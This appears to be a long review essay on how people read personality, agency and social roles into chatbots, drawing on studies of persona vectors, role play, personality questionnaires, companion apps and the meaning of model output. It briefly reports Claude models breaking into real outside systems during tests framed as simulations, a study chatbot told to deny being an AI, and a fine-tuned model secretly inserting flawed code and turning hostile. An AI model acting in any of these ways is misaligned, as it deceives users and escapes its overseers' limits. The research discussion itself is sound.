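| Turns, a name and a voice | A chat window headed "Claude" | Interface |

The interviewee in Heidelberg University's *In Conversation* cites a chatbot's statement, "I am aware that I'm not a human being," as an example of how these sources can conflict. The words "I" and "aware" suggest a human speaker, and the model learned these words from texts that people wrote. The denial more likely comes from post-training, because people rarely deny being human in writing.

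Differences between chatbots are further evidence that users' impressions come partly from the system itself. Copilot used emojis and sounded like a companion, while Claude was formal and showed less emotion. Since all large models learn from broadly similar text, post-training or the system prompt probably explains most of the contrast. Companies also work on personality deliberately, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that Anthropic has a "Personality Alignment" team. Karami and colleagues think that politeness, empathy and offers of service look designed, but that vivid descriptions of inner states may have emerged by accident from human text.

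When chatbots ask users questions, they are mostly inviting them to continue the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues found that models rarely asked users what they meant, so a question like "So what do you think?" is weak evidence that the chatbot needs the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of this developers could remove. *Humanizing Machines* treats human-like cues as something designers can strengthen or weaken to match what a system can do. Karami and colleagues doubt that designers have that much control, because disclaimers and human-like expressions appeared in the same conversations. Maeda notes that even "As an AI language model, I cannot…" presents the model as the one acting. The experiment with "the system" shows that a developer can remove "I", but a reply that says "the system recommends honesty" still gives advice.

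### Role play and what lies behind it

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a part. Unlike a list of features, this idea could explain why the features occur together, as if they belonged to one character. On this account, people can say that the character wants to help without assuming that the model has human desires.

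Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as keeping open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrowing that range with each new word. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer every question consistently without having settled on one. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot might name a mouse. If the user then regenerates that answer, the chatbot might name a hamster, which also fits all the earlier replies.

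Similarly, a user who sees a settled opinion behind "be honest with her" may have attributed to the model a commitment it never made. This argument is weaker for newer systems. A model with a hidden chain of thought can write down "hamster" before the game begins and keep to it, and the work on rhyming couplets shows that models sometimes represent a later word before writing it.

Later research looked for the character in the model's internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues gave a model two opposite instructions, for example one to flatter and one to avoid flattery. They asked it the same questions under each instruction, recorded this activity, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting list of numbers, called a persona vector, represents the difference between flattering and not flattering.

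The researchers then added the vector to the model's activity as it wrote, and the replies became more flattering. They could also predict how strongly a reply would show the trait by measuring how far the activity pointed in that direction before the reply began, with correlations of roughly 0.75 to 0.83 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). In these experiments the questions stayed the same and only the system changed, so the system enacted the change in the text. The tests used two fairly small models and concentrated on three traits: flattery, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. Adding the "evil" vector makes a model write text that judges call evil, but this does not show that the model means harm.

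In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues instructed three open models to play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity for each. It differed mainly in how closely it resembled the default assistant's. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the assistant's, the models more readily took on other identities.

Conversations could have a similar effect. In simulated chats, coding help kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like talks and discussions of the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. The therapy study that Dolan describes combined both of these last two kinds of talk, and Dawkins spent much of his time with Claudia discussing its nature. If his model behaved like the three in the simulated chats, his choice of subject may have changed the character he was talking to.

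In their essay on persona selection, Marks and colleagues describe a post-trained model as predicting the words of one character. Part of their evidence is the way traits spread during training. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and the model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The hostility largely disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a class.

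The code was equally flawed in both cases. The persona account explains the difference by the sort of character who would have written it in each case. Someone who secretly sabotages a user's program is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who helps with a lesson on security is not. Training makes the character that fits the code more probable, along with that character's other traits. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything lies behind the character, such as a network with its own goals, or only something like a simulation engine.

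In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers what a user is addressing. The model is a poor candidate because one set of parameters serves millions of people in different conversations. A particular computer is no better, because a company may process one message on one machine and the next on another. Chalmers favours something that lasts as long as the conversation, such as a virtual instance of the model or the thread that connects its successive states.

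He also suggests that we can credit such an interlocutor with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if others can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has conscious experience. A chatbot that consistently recommends honesty and adapts its arguments when the user objects could thus have a quasi-desire for the user to be honest.

Chalmers and Shanahan disagree about whether the character is only a part that the system plays. An actor who plays a doctor has other beliefs and a life offstage, and can stop acting. Chalmers argues that if post-training has made the assistant's dispositions stable, the system realises that character rather than pretending to be it. Lu's results are consistent with both views, because the assistant is a measurable default, but a long enough conversation on certain subjects can move a model some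 way from it.

### Is the personality only projected?

If Maeda and Quan-Haase are right that the personality people find in a chatbot is probably just their own projection, stable differences between chatbots should disappear when nobody interprets their output. One way to check is to give chatbots questionnaires, because a computer can add up the scores.

According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff gave seven language models and 70 people such questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. The models' answers indicated more agreeableness and conscientiousness than the people's, and less neuroticism. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* adds that the models differed clearly from one another, and that Big Five scores correlated at 0.88 with those from a repeat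 test a day later.

Newer models have similar profiles. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness over 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with a human average of 3.66. For neuroticism, GPT-5 averaged 2.11 and people 3.04. A reader's loneliness or goodwill cannot explain these scores, so the personality is not only a projection, at least in how models describe themselves.

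Körner and colleagues also tested whether personality could be judged from free text. They collected 140 self-descriptions in German, half written by the people and half by the models. Ten human judges and six language models then rated each author's personality and guessed whether the author was human. The judges did better than chance on six of the seven traits, all except narcissism. On average, their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.28 for the human judges and 0.33 for the model judges, which means that the ratings and scores shared about 8% and 11% of their variation.

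The published accounts differ on whose personality traits the judges identified. Asharq Al-Awsat describes the task as inferring the traits of the human participants, but Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that people could identify traits in text by an AI. If the correlations come only from the human texts, they show that judges can infer people's traits from writing but are not evidence about chatbots. Even if they include the AI texts, these came from only seven systems, a small sample for estimating how well people can tell one system's traits from another's.

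Judges can also agree with one another without being right, because they may share a stereotype. If all of them associate long, orderly writing with conscientious people, they will rate the author of any long, orderly text as conscientious. The AI texts were considerably longer than the human ones, and the human judges rated them higher on most traits. Such agreement shows that different readers respond alike to features of the text, but not that a trait produced those features.

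A match between judges' ratings and questionnaire answers is better evidence, but it means less for a chatbot than for a person. A person who ticks "I keep my promises" can draw on years of promises kept and broken. A chatbot without such a history answers the questionnaire by producing more text in the assistant's voice, as it does when it describes itself, so a match shows that the voice is consistent.

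Readers also seem to recognise this voice. When human judges guessed who wrote each text, they correctly identified 71% of the AI texts and 95% of the human ones. Eight of the ten judges mentioned length as a clue, and when the researchers compared texts of more similar length, overall accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. That is still well above the 50% expected by chance, so the judges were noticing something besides length.

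It is more doubtful that the traits extend to chatbots' behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tracked models' trait profiles through the stages of training and compared them with behaviour in tasks designed to reveal the same traits. Post-training made the profiles more stable, but a model's description of itself did not reliably predict its behaviour. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found only weak agreement between chatbots' questionnaire answers and the personality people perceived after talking with them.

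Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a personality test that Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues developed for chatbots and used on 18 models. They could also change the models' traits with prompts. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot may describe itself as very agreeable and still act aggressively in a real task under the same prompts. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* cites a study in which models showed one personality in original posts and another in replies, while people showed the same personality in both.

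A user who calls a chatbot polite may therefore be describing only its text. But the questionnaires give little support for expecting a polite chatbot to be careful with a bank account.

### When the output is an action

Many chatbots can now use tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. If a user connects such a system to a bank account and asks it to settle the matter of the sister, it might write a command to transfer £300. The command consists of tokens, like the advice to be honest, but a banking program can execute it without inferring an adviser behind it. The balance then falls by £300 whether the user thinks of the chatbot as a friend or a calculator.

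Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests that their instructions described as simulations. Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated in 2023 that role play could do real harm. They wrote that learning the chatbot was only playing a role would be little comfort to someone who had sent real money.

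Agency in this functional sense means choosing actions that lead towards a goal and adjusting them when something gets in the way. Anyone can test for it by adding an obstacle. If the current account is empty and the system moves £300 from savings to complete the transfer, it has changed its actions to reach its goal. This adjustment happens whether or not a reader sees the system as an agent, so projection cannot explain all of a chatbot's agency.

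It is harder to say whether the system intended the payment. On Chalmers's approach, adapting in this way may be enough for the system to have a quasi-desire to pay the sister. Those who think intention also requires understanding what money and sisters are would want more evidence, such as the system stopping when it learns that the sister has died or has already borrowed the money elsewhere.

Pursuing a goal skilfully does not show that a system has experiences. A thermostat also corrects for an open window, and although a tool-using model does far more, this is evidence only of greater skill. Responsibility is a separate question about who must answer for the outcome. If a model transfers £300 by mistake, it cannot repay the money from its own funds, and the user will have to take the matter up with the bank or the developer. A system can therefore act without being to blame for the result,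 and a company can be to blame even if its machine intended nothing.

### What models assume about their users

Models also fill in what people leave out. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI. The documents all drew on the same 1,625 scenarios but gave users different motives. One copy was trained on documents in which most users want to help others, another on documents in which most want to exploit them, and two more on documents about ordinary self-interest or simply getting a task done.

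The copy that had read about exploiters attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The copies also played a game in which a player starts with $10 and may send some of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. When the partner had a record of returning little, the copy that had read about exploiters sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

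This reverses the test for projection. The request stays the same while the model reading it varies, so the difference in attributed motives comes from the model. Kumar and colleagues created these assumptions on purpose, and their results do not show what any commercial chatbot assumes. But the models' beliefs about users shifted even when hostile documents made up 1% of the training text, so a model could plausibly acquire such assumptions from ordinary reporting on how people misuse AI.

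Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that models often assume, without saying so, that a user is looking for validation, and that such assumptions contribute to flattery. A model might likewise assume that people who ask how to refuse a loan are looking for an excuse. If so, a user who read suspicion into the reply "I think you should be honest with her" would have been right.

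## Social roles and the question of one-sidedness

A user who reads suspicion into one reply about her sister may forget it by evening. But if she returns several times that week to discuss the loan, she may begin to think of the chatbot as the one she talks to about her family. The chatbot then has a social role, a position with expectations about how both parties behave. People expect a therapist to listen and to remember what they said last time, and a therapist expects patients to speak frankly.

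Maeda and Quan-Haase call this step role assignment. They suggest that users assign roles partly because they lack a good vocabulary for what a language model does, and so borrow the names of human jobs. A job name also helps users decide what to ask for. For example, students who write English as a second language treat ChatGPT as a writing assistant, and Harvard used a chatbot as a computer science lecturer.

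### How a role settles

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "You're easier to talk to than my old therapist." She has given it the role of a therapist. People adapt how they speak to whoever they think is listening, and Maeda and Quan-Haase argue that someone who treats a chatbot as a therapist may come to act as its patient. Patients talk about their feelings and their past, so her next message describes how her mother always took her sister's side. Friendly replies encourage this kind of disclosure. For example, the avatars in Replika, a companion app, produce lines such as "I'm here to listen and support you, no matter what."

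Maeda and Quan-Haase describe a feedback loop but do not explain why the next reply should fit the role. It probably fits because the model continues the conversation so far, and a conversation that has resembled therapy is likely to go on that way. The reply may be a question about how it felt to come second to her sister. A therapist might well ask that, so the user now has more evidence for a role that she introduced herself.

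Maeda and Quan-Haase use the term "parasocial trust" for the one-sided trust that establishes a chatbot in a role. They mean affective trust, a feeling of safety with someone, as opposed to cognitive trust, which depends on judging someone's competence. A user may feel safe telling a chatbot about her mother without having any view on whether its advice is good.

A positive feedback loop of this kind could level off or keep growing. Suppose each personal message draws a fitting reply, and the reply prompts half as much disclosure as the message contained. Total disclosure then approaches twice the original amount (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each reply prompted slightly more disclosure than the message before it contained, the total would grow until something else stopped it, such as embarrassment or the need to sleep. Maeda and Quan-Haase describe roles that stabilise, which suggests the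 first pattern, but they have no data on either.

Projective desire, in which users project to make up for something they lack, can influence which role they assign the chatbot. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed a man who felt isolated after moving to a new city and began to use ChatGPT "like a counselor". A divorced father told them that his Replika gave him all he needed without the baggage a human partner would bring. These cases fit the idea, but projective desire requires more than a chatbot meeting a need. The user must also see in the chatbot some wish to be there for them. Someone who wants conversation at midnight can get it from a chatbot without attributing any such wish to it.

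Disclosure is not good evidence of projection either. Maeda and Quan-Haase mention a study in which grieving people confided in chatbots because they found them less judgmental than people. These users disclosed more because they thought the chatbot had less of a mind. The loop can therefore start whether users see the chatbot as more human or less human.

### Who gives a chatbot its role

A role can come from the user, the product's design, or an institution such as a university or a state. One way to identify the source is to ask what would end the role.

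| Source | Example | What would end the role |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A father confides in ChatGPT about his son's illness | He stops confiding in it |
| The product's design | A chatbot on character.ai presents itself as a psychologist | Its makers change or remove the character |
| An institution | A university has a chatbot teach on a course | The university withdraws it |

The sources often combine. Replika's makers offer a choice of relationships, including friend and romantic partner, and the user picks one.

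Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who had all used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 possible roles, with 16 being the most important. The table shows the average ranks for six of them.

| Role | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool | 14.0 | 7.8 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
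| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

Most people used each product roughly as its makers advertise it, yet the role of "adviser" ranked third for ChatGPT and second for Replika. The differences between the products may not all come from design, because people choose which app to install. Replika's users reported more depression and a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise, and either might lead someone to look for a friend in an app. Randomly assigning people to the two products would show how much the products contribute to the differences.

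In the 30 interviews, users gave chatbots many roles that the companies had not marketed. About a third of the ChatGPT users had come to use it for emotional support, and about half of the Replika users used their companion for practical tasks, such as help with writing. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor. She told the mentor all about the friend and used the mentor almost as a relationship counsellor.

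The survey also supports the distinction between the two kinds of trust. Replika users scored much higher than ChatGPT users on affective trust (5.7 against 4.0), measured with statements such as being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot. Their cognitive trust scores were nearly the same (4.6 and 4.5). People who mainly treat a chatbot as a friend therefore feel safer with it but do not rate it as much more competent. This fits the idea that affective trust goes with the role, although the survey cannot show which produced the other.

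### Asking a chatbot who was wrong

Users can also assign a role without naming it. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, give the example of Jason, who quarrelled with his sister-in-law about wearing a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, then asked a chatbot whether he was wrong. They argue that people normally ask only what they think the listener can answer, so Jason presupposes that the chatbot can make a moral judgement. Such a judgement requires values that people acquire by living in a society, so Jason has treated the chatbot as human in this respect, whether or not he meant to.

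Ayad and Mitra tested how four models respond to everyday dilemmas. They took 23 kinds of dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, choosing posts on which the strangers had disagreed. They then had a model write 690 queries, three for each combination of a dilemma and one of ten relationships, such as partner or coworker.

All four models complied at least partly with every request, and none told the user that a language model cannot make such a judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 Mini and the two Llama models more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong. The models also differed in how personal they sounded. Gemini used the first person in 84% of its responses and GPT-4.1 Mini in only 12%, although GPT-4.1 Mini's style was warmer.

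These results show that the models take on the role of moral adviser, but it is less clear that they reinforce a mistake. Jason might consult a chatbot as he would a book on etiquette, to learn what people generally think about dirty T-shirts at parties. Ayad and Mitra acknowledge that users may not apply the assumptions of human conversation to machines. Their scheme counts a response as partial compliance if it sets out both sides and leaves the verdict to Jason, although such a response also leaves part of the role unfilled. Another model classified the responses, and the two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only moderately. The study had no human users, so it cannot show whether anyone's view of the chatbot changed. Stronger models have since replaced all four that were tested.

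### A prescriber in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health can issue a patient's first acne prescription. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the patient's health details to choose among eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber to allow the pilot.

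The software has this role whatever users project onto it. One patient may think of it as a kindly dermatologist and another as a form with a camera, but both can collect the same cream. The role depends on the state's permission as well as the app's design, because without that permission the same app could only make suggestions.

Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. The software's role could change even if the software itself stays the same. At first it drafts prescriptions for a physician to approve, but by the last stage up to 90% of them could reach patients without a physician ever seeing them. According to NDTV Profit's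 *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, the software refers cases that raise concerns to a human doctor.

Utah has given the AI a narrower position than a doctor's. NDTV Profit points out that being in the state's scheme does not mean Utah has approved or certified the technology. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, describes letting a company operate outside the normal regulations "for a little while" to see whether the result is beneficial. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, even though no clinician writes it. The company must report harmful reactions within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

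A human prescriber both makes the decision and is responsible for it. Utah has given the decision to the software but left people and a company responsible for it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine independently. He may be right, but the software would still have the role, because institutions can assign a role to someone who performs it badly.

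The patient's role is also official. Nolla's patients upload photographs and report their family history because the app prompts them to, so they complete the disclosure step of Maeda and Quan-Haase's loop without needing to feel close to anyone. But a patient who believes at a weekly check-in that the app is pleased with her skin is still making a projective inference, even though she did not invent the app's role as prescriber.

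### Showing users the instructions

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day, let people talk to it for about a month and then showed them its instructions. The 22 participants, whose average age was 24, held about 192 chat sessions. They knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, but Day was instructed to present itself as a human friend. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it was not an AI.

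Before each session, one model reread the participant's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of memories and a set of goals for the conversation. A second model then conducted the chat using these notes. Day also used one of two strategies. In one, it kept digging into a topic even if the participant tried to avoid it. In the other, it got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the participants experienced both.

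In the final interview, participants went through their chats and explained what had struck them. Half reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. The researchers then revealed the profiles, memories, goals and strategies. Participants could now check what they had read into the text, which chatbot users can rarely do.

Some of their readings were right. Day did have an agenda, in that its notes for one participant included the goal of understanding the roots of her guilt. But one participant wrongly thought that Day had learned not to go deeper, when it was following the strategy that never does. The impression that Day came to suit a person better over time was partly right, because the system did update its profile of each participant, though its strategy depended only on the date.

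Yun and colleagues report that the reveal changed how all 22 participants saw the conversations, but the quotations in their paper show that it mattered far more to some than to others. One woman decided that Day had been the "mastermind" of their conversations. Another thought the information made no difference, because people can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. Afterwards, 16 still credited Day with adapting to them, and participants went on saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Such phrases are weak evidence of belief, but they show that the social description was still useful to participants who knew about the instructions.

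All the participants negotiated a role for Day, such as tool, therapist or friend, and each role came with different expectations about who should lead. One man likened himself to a podcast host with Day as his captive audience, and answered its questions at length. When he wanted more control, he treated Day as a tool and gave it short commands. His own role changed with the one he gave Day, as the idea of complementary roles predicts.

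The study also offers some support for the loop. Thirteen participants became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details about them. The opposite happened with one woman, who felt uncomfortable talking to an AI and gave short answers. This led Day to change the subject, which made her more uncomfortable. Others opened up without seeing Day as a person. One man found some things easier to say "knowing that it's an AI".

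All of this comes from interviews. Yun and colleagues did not measure perceived agency on a scale before and after the reveal, and they did not interview a comparison group without the reveal. The people who asked participants whether Day now seemed less of an agent had also built Day. Participants probably disclosed less than they would have at home, since the researchers had told them to talk as if in a coffee shop where anyone might overhear.

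### Is the relation parasocial?

The sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in 1956 to explain why viewers feel they know people on television. A host looks into the camera, chats and seems to wait for an answer, but cannot hear one. Horton and Wohl described this kind of encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". They also thought viewers owe the performer nothing, because viewers can stop watching.

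The word "parasocial" has since spread to chatbots. Cambridge Dictionary, which made it the word of 2025, now includes connections with an artificial intelligence in its definition. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that it is a mistake to call any human interaction with a conversational agent parasocial. She compares chatbots with Horton and Wohl's account point by point.

| Parasocial relation | Banks's answer for chatbots |
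|---|---|
| One-sided and non-dialectical | Each party's turn depends on what the other has just said |
| Controlled by the performer | Both shape the conversation |
| Imaginary | The machine, its messages and the relationship all exist |
| Draws the viewer into a fiction | The person and the machine create the relation together |
| No mutual development | Many systems adapt to their users, who change too |
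| No obligation or effort | People work at the relationship and feel responsible for the machine |

Her answer to the charge of one-sidedness is the most convincing. If the user with the sister writes, "Actually, she paid me back in March," the chatbot will probably reply differently, which no television host could do. The *Day* participants could also redirect the conversation, and one of them questioned Day instead of answering it. Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the research and found that researchers tend to misread parasocial interaction as a matter of reciprocity and sociability. Liu also urges them to keep the concept within its intended bounds.

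Banks is right that the machine does not control the conversation alone, but her two-party account omits the company that provides the chatbot. Yun and colleagues call the provider an "invisible third actor" because it can change the chatbot's behaviour without telling the user. Television has producers too, so in this respect chatbots are more like the television Horton and Wohl described than Banks allows.

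Banks's points about fiction depend on the product. She notes that machines do not necessarily take on fictional personas, but Day did when it claimed to have had leftover pizza. Manoli and colleagues interviewed a man who described himself as married to his Replika and expecting a virtual child, but who also called this world make-believe. It was still a story, although he was helping to write it, unlike a television viewer.

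Mutual development also varies. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations starts afresh each time, however much the user has changed. Horton and Wohl thought a performer could not revise the aims of the relationship together with the viewer. Day came closer to doing this, because its notes grew and its goals for each person changed with them. The woman with two Replikas feels a real obligation, but it is only on her side. She backs up a chat at least once a month because she feels she owes it to her companion.

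### Obligation and care

One could accept all of Banks's observations and still argue that responding to a person is different from owing them anything or caring about them. A friend who listens to a long story about a loan gives up an evening, could have refused and may expect the same in return, while a chatbot gives up nothing by listening. Maeda and Quan-Haase contrast celebrities, who depend on fans and can disappoint them, with representations of people, which can have no such stakes or responsibilities. They count chatbots with stable roles among these representations.

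Users often like the one-sidedness of these relationships. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes AI companions as "free of the reciprocal demands characteristic of human relationships". People can also end or edit the relationship as they please. One woman in the interviews asked her Replika whether it ought to tell her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two, and she was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness. Her distress was genuine, but she then erased the conversation from its memory, which she could not have done with a human partner.

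Banks answers partly by defining reciprocity as exchanges in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's. She deliberately leaves out understanding and obligation, because people often fail to meet such conditions themselves. Her definition is easy to apply to machines, but it is also very broad. It covers even entering a PIN at a cash machine, since what the customer and the machine each do next depends on what the other just did. Banks says that chatbots also take part in making meaning, which a cash machine hardly does. But then the relation is social because of that ability, and mutual dependence alone is not enough to make it so.

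She also answers that many social relations are unequal. Children cannot leave their parents, friends differ in power, and people treat dogs as companions while reading more into them than may be there. If projection made a relation parasocial, she argues, nearly every relation would be. These examples show that social relations don't require equal obligations. They are a weaker reply to the point about stakes, because a child or a dog can be hurt, frightened or neglected, so something matters to both parties, and whether anything matters to a chatbot is still in dispute.

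Banks would say that a critic who assumes the answer is no is presenting a philosophical position as a fact about technology. That is fair, but it is equally true of anyone who assumes the answer is yes. She also appeals to the problem of other minds, the difficulty of knowing for certain what another being experiences. That difficulty varies, since people have far better grounds for thinking that a dog feels pain than for thinking that a chatbot does.

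Whether users are owed something is easier to settle than whether the chatbot cares about them, because the obligation does not have to come from the machine. The patients in Utah are owed a review of at least some prescriptions and a report to the state if something goes wrong, whatever the software experiences. A user who confides in a general-purpose chatbot about her mother has no comparable promise from the therapy profession, even if the replies sound just like a therapist's. The relation can be one-sided in that respect, and a change in the law could alter that without any change to the model.

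Banks also warns that the word "parasocial" stigmatises users by implying that their relationships are unreal. Some users do feel judged, and one man told Manoli and colleagues that his family and friends would think he was crazy if they knew about his Replika. The risk of stigma is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the word is accurate.

### Projective inference without "parasocial"

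If we stop calling chatbot conversations one-sided, we also have to drop part of Maeda and Quan-Haase's account. They describe a chat as "two lines of unidirectional communication", one of them a series of statistical functions. That description is hard to maintain when each reply depends on the last message, however the model computes it.

Projective inference does not require a one-sided relationship, since users can supply context and intentions during a real exchange. Banks objects that talk of projection assumes people are imagining things when they may be interpreting real social signals. Her objection counts against Maeda and Quan-Haase's view that a chatbot has no intentions, but not against a definition that allows users' inferences to be correct, as when participants rightly suspected that Day had an agenda.

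Role assignment and complementary roles also still apply, since both describe what users do. So does projective desire, as long as there is evidence of longing and not just of a need that the chatbot meets. Parasocial trust would need a new name. The survey of ChatGPT and Replika users suggests that affective trust is distinct and worth measuring, and researchers could then ask who, if anyone, is accountable to the person who trusts the chatbot.

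Suppose the user finally tells her sister that she can't lend the money, and reports this to the chatbot. It replies, "I'm so glad you told her." The reply is contingent on what she reported, and would have been different if she had said she lost her nerve. It also fits the role she has given the chatbot. But the model ordinarily computes nothing about her between her messages, so if she concludes that someone had been hoping all week that she would manage it, she has added that part herself.

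## Whether there is advice without an adviser

If nobody had been hoping all week that the user would tell her sister, perhaps nobody had advised her to do so either. Maeda and Quan-Haase's account of projective inference rests on an argument of this kind:

1. Advice requires a speaker who means to guide the hearer.
2. A language model means nothing by its words.
3. So the reader supplies the advice.

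If both premises are true, the model gave no advice. It doesn't follow that the reader supplied the advice, because it could have come from someone else, such as the company that runs the chatbot. "Advice" can also mean either the act of advising someone or a recommendation that people can follow, pass on or look up. Someone who buys a second-hand book and finds "Never lend to family" pencilled in the margin has found some advice, although the previous owner was not advising her and may have been writing to himself. A recommendation, unlike an act of advising, may not need an adviser, provided that the words mean something.

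### The octopus and the ant

In 2020, Bender and Koller used a thought experiment to illustrate their view that a model trained only on text has no access to meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

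For a while A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", since B used to write such things when A mentioned ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A could interpret them.

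The bear emergency no longer works well as a test. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a model of the time, and got useless replies. A current chatbot would do much better because its training text includes plenty about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that an octopus that had read more would be more helpful but would still never have encountered a bear. The octopus's failure in the emergency would then no longer be part of the evidence. The argument would depend on the claim that words mean nothing unless whoever produces them has had contact with what they refer to, which implies that a chatbot that has never had a sister cannot mean anything by "her".

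In *Brains in a vat*, a chapter first published in 1981, Hilary Putnam imagines an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say on reflection that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him and did not intend to depict him. If a chatbot's reply were like the ant's line, it would only look like advice.

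In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt this example to sentences. Some ants accidentally trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke sends the same words in a text message. Luke is wrong, because the proof was Gödel's. The only sentence he has ever read about Peano contained the same mistake. Luke has still said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

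Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the word "Peano". Luke picked it up from a writer who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because his one belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. Similarly, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

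A language model's training text has a history of the same kind, so having seen only text does not stop the model's words from referring to things. On this view, whether they do refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They also note that Bender and Koller were mainly asking a different question, whether a model could learn what words refer to. The questions differ because a word can refer to something its user knows almost nothing about.

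The comparison with the ant is even weaker, because a chatbot's resemblance to an adviser is not a coincidence, unlike the resemblance of the ant's line to Churchill.

### Words that nobody meant

Grice's theory of implicature describes how hearers work out what a speaker left unsaid. Grice also explained meaning itself in terms of a speaker's intention to affect an audience. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) accepts that chatbots probably have no such intentions but argues that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings anyway.

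Much of their evidence comes from human mistakes. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but accidentally says "rats", has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" kept its meaning even though the contestant never intended to use it. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

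Stone and Stojnić hold that a mark is a word because of how it came about. Speakers select words from a mental store, and each word traces back through other speakers to the person who coined it. Waves that leave the shape of "Spain" on a beach do not select a word. A language model does something close to what speakers do. In training, it comes to represent "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din", for example, and these representations affect which words it produces. Its output therefore has the kind of history that makes it words, even if the model intends nothing by them. Similarly, a chess program's output counts as a move even though the program does not deliberately follow the rules.

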